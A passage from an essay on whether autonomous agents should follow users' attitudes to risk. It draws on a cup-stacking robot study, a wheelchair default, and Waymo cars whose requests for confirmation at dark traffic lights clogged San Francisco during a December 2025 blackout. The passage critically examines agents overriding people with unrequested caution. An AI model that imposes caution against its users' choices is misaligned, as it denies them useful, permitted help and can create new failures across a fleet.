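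The drivers who stopped at the yellow light show that telling people the odds doesn't always change their choice. If people keep their choice after learning the odds, a designer who overrides it can no longer claim to be correcting a mistaken belief about the odds.

Overriding people can also make an agent less useful, whether it takes more risk than they would or less. Kwon and colleagues had ten people build towers of cups with a robot arm. One version of the robot expected them to choose the unstable tower, which was worth slightly more on average. The participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so this robot often reached for a cup they wanted. They finished faster with a version that anticipated their caution. The experiment shows the benefit of predicting a person's choices, but it doesn't settle whose attitude to risk a robot should follow when it works alone.

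Some people want an agent to be more careful than they are, and in that case extra caution respects their choice. A woman in San Francisco told Bindley that she makes rolling stops, slowing down at a stop sign without quite stopping, but only when it's safe. She didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when one was safe.

For the man with the wheelchair, a sensible compromise is for the chair to take the detour by default and the ramp when he asks for it. The default protects him if the chair has misread his recordings, and he still makes the final decision. This works less well when there's no time for the user to choose, as when a car has to brake.

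### New behaviour and new failures

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company to confirm that they have made the safest choice. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the failure cut power to nearly a third of the city and that the number of dark lights was a main cause of the gridlock. But Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes the company's admission that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed the replies. Cars stopped in the road, and some blocked other Waymos.

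A precaution that works for one car can fail for a fleet, and testing a single car at a dark traffic light would not reveal the problem. Suppose operators can answer 60 requests a minute from cars and normally receive 20, but receive 90 during a power failure. The backlog then grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and each new car waits about 10 minutes.

No human demonstrator calls an office for confirmation at a dark traffic light, so an agent that only copied people would not have failed in this way. This is good evidence for the objection that departing from demonstrated behaviour creates new risks. Waymo's remedy also made its cars behave more like human drivers. According to Smart Cities Dive, an update would let them cross such intersections "more decisively".

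Engineers can test a new precaution before relying on it, but the tests have to include situations in which many agents use it at once, and those may be as rare as the disasters missing from the demonstrations. Small departures from the demonstrations are easier to check than large ones. If a car follows its demonstrator's route at a slightly lower speed, engineers can compare its driving with recordings of hers at almost every point, which they can't do if it takes a new route or waits for permission.
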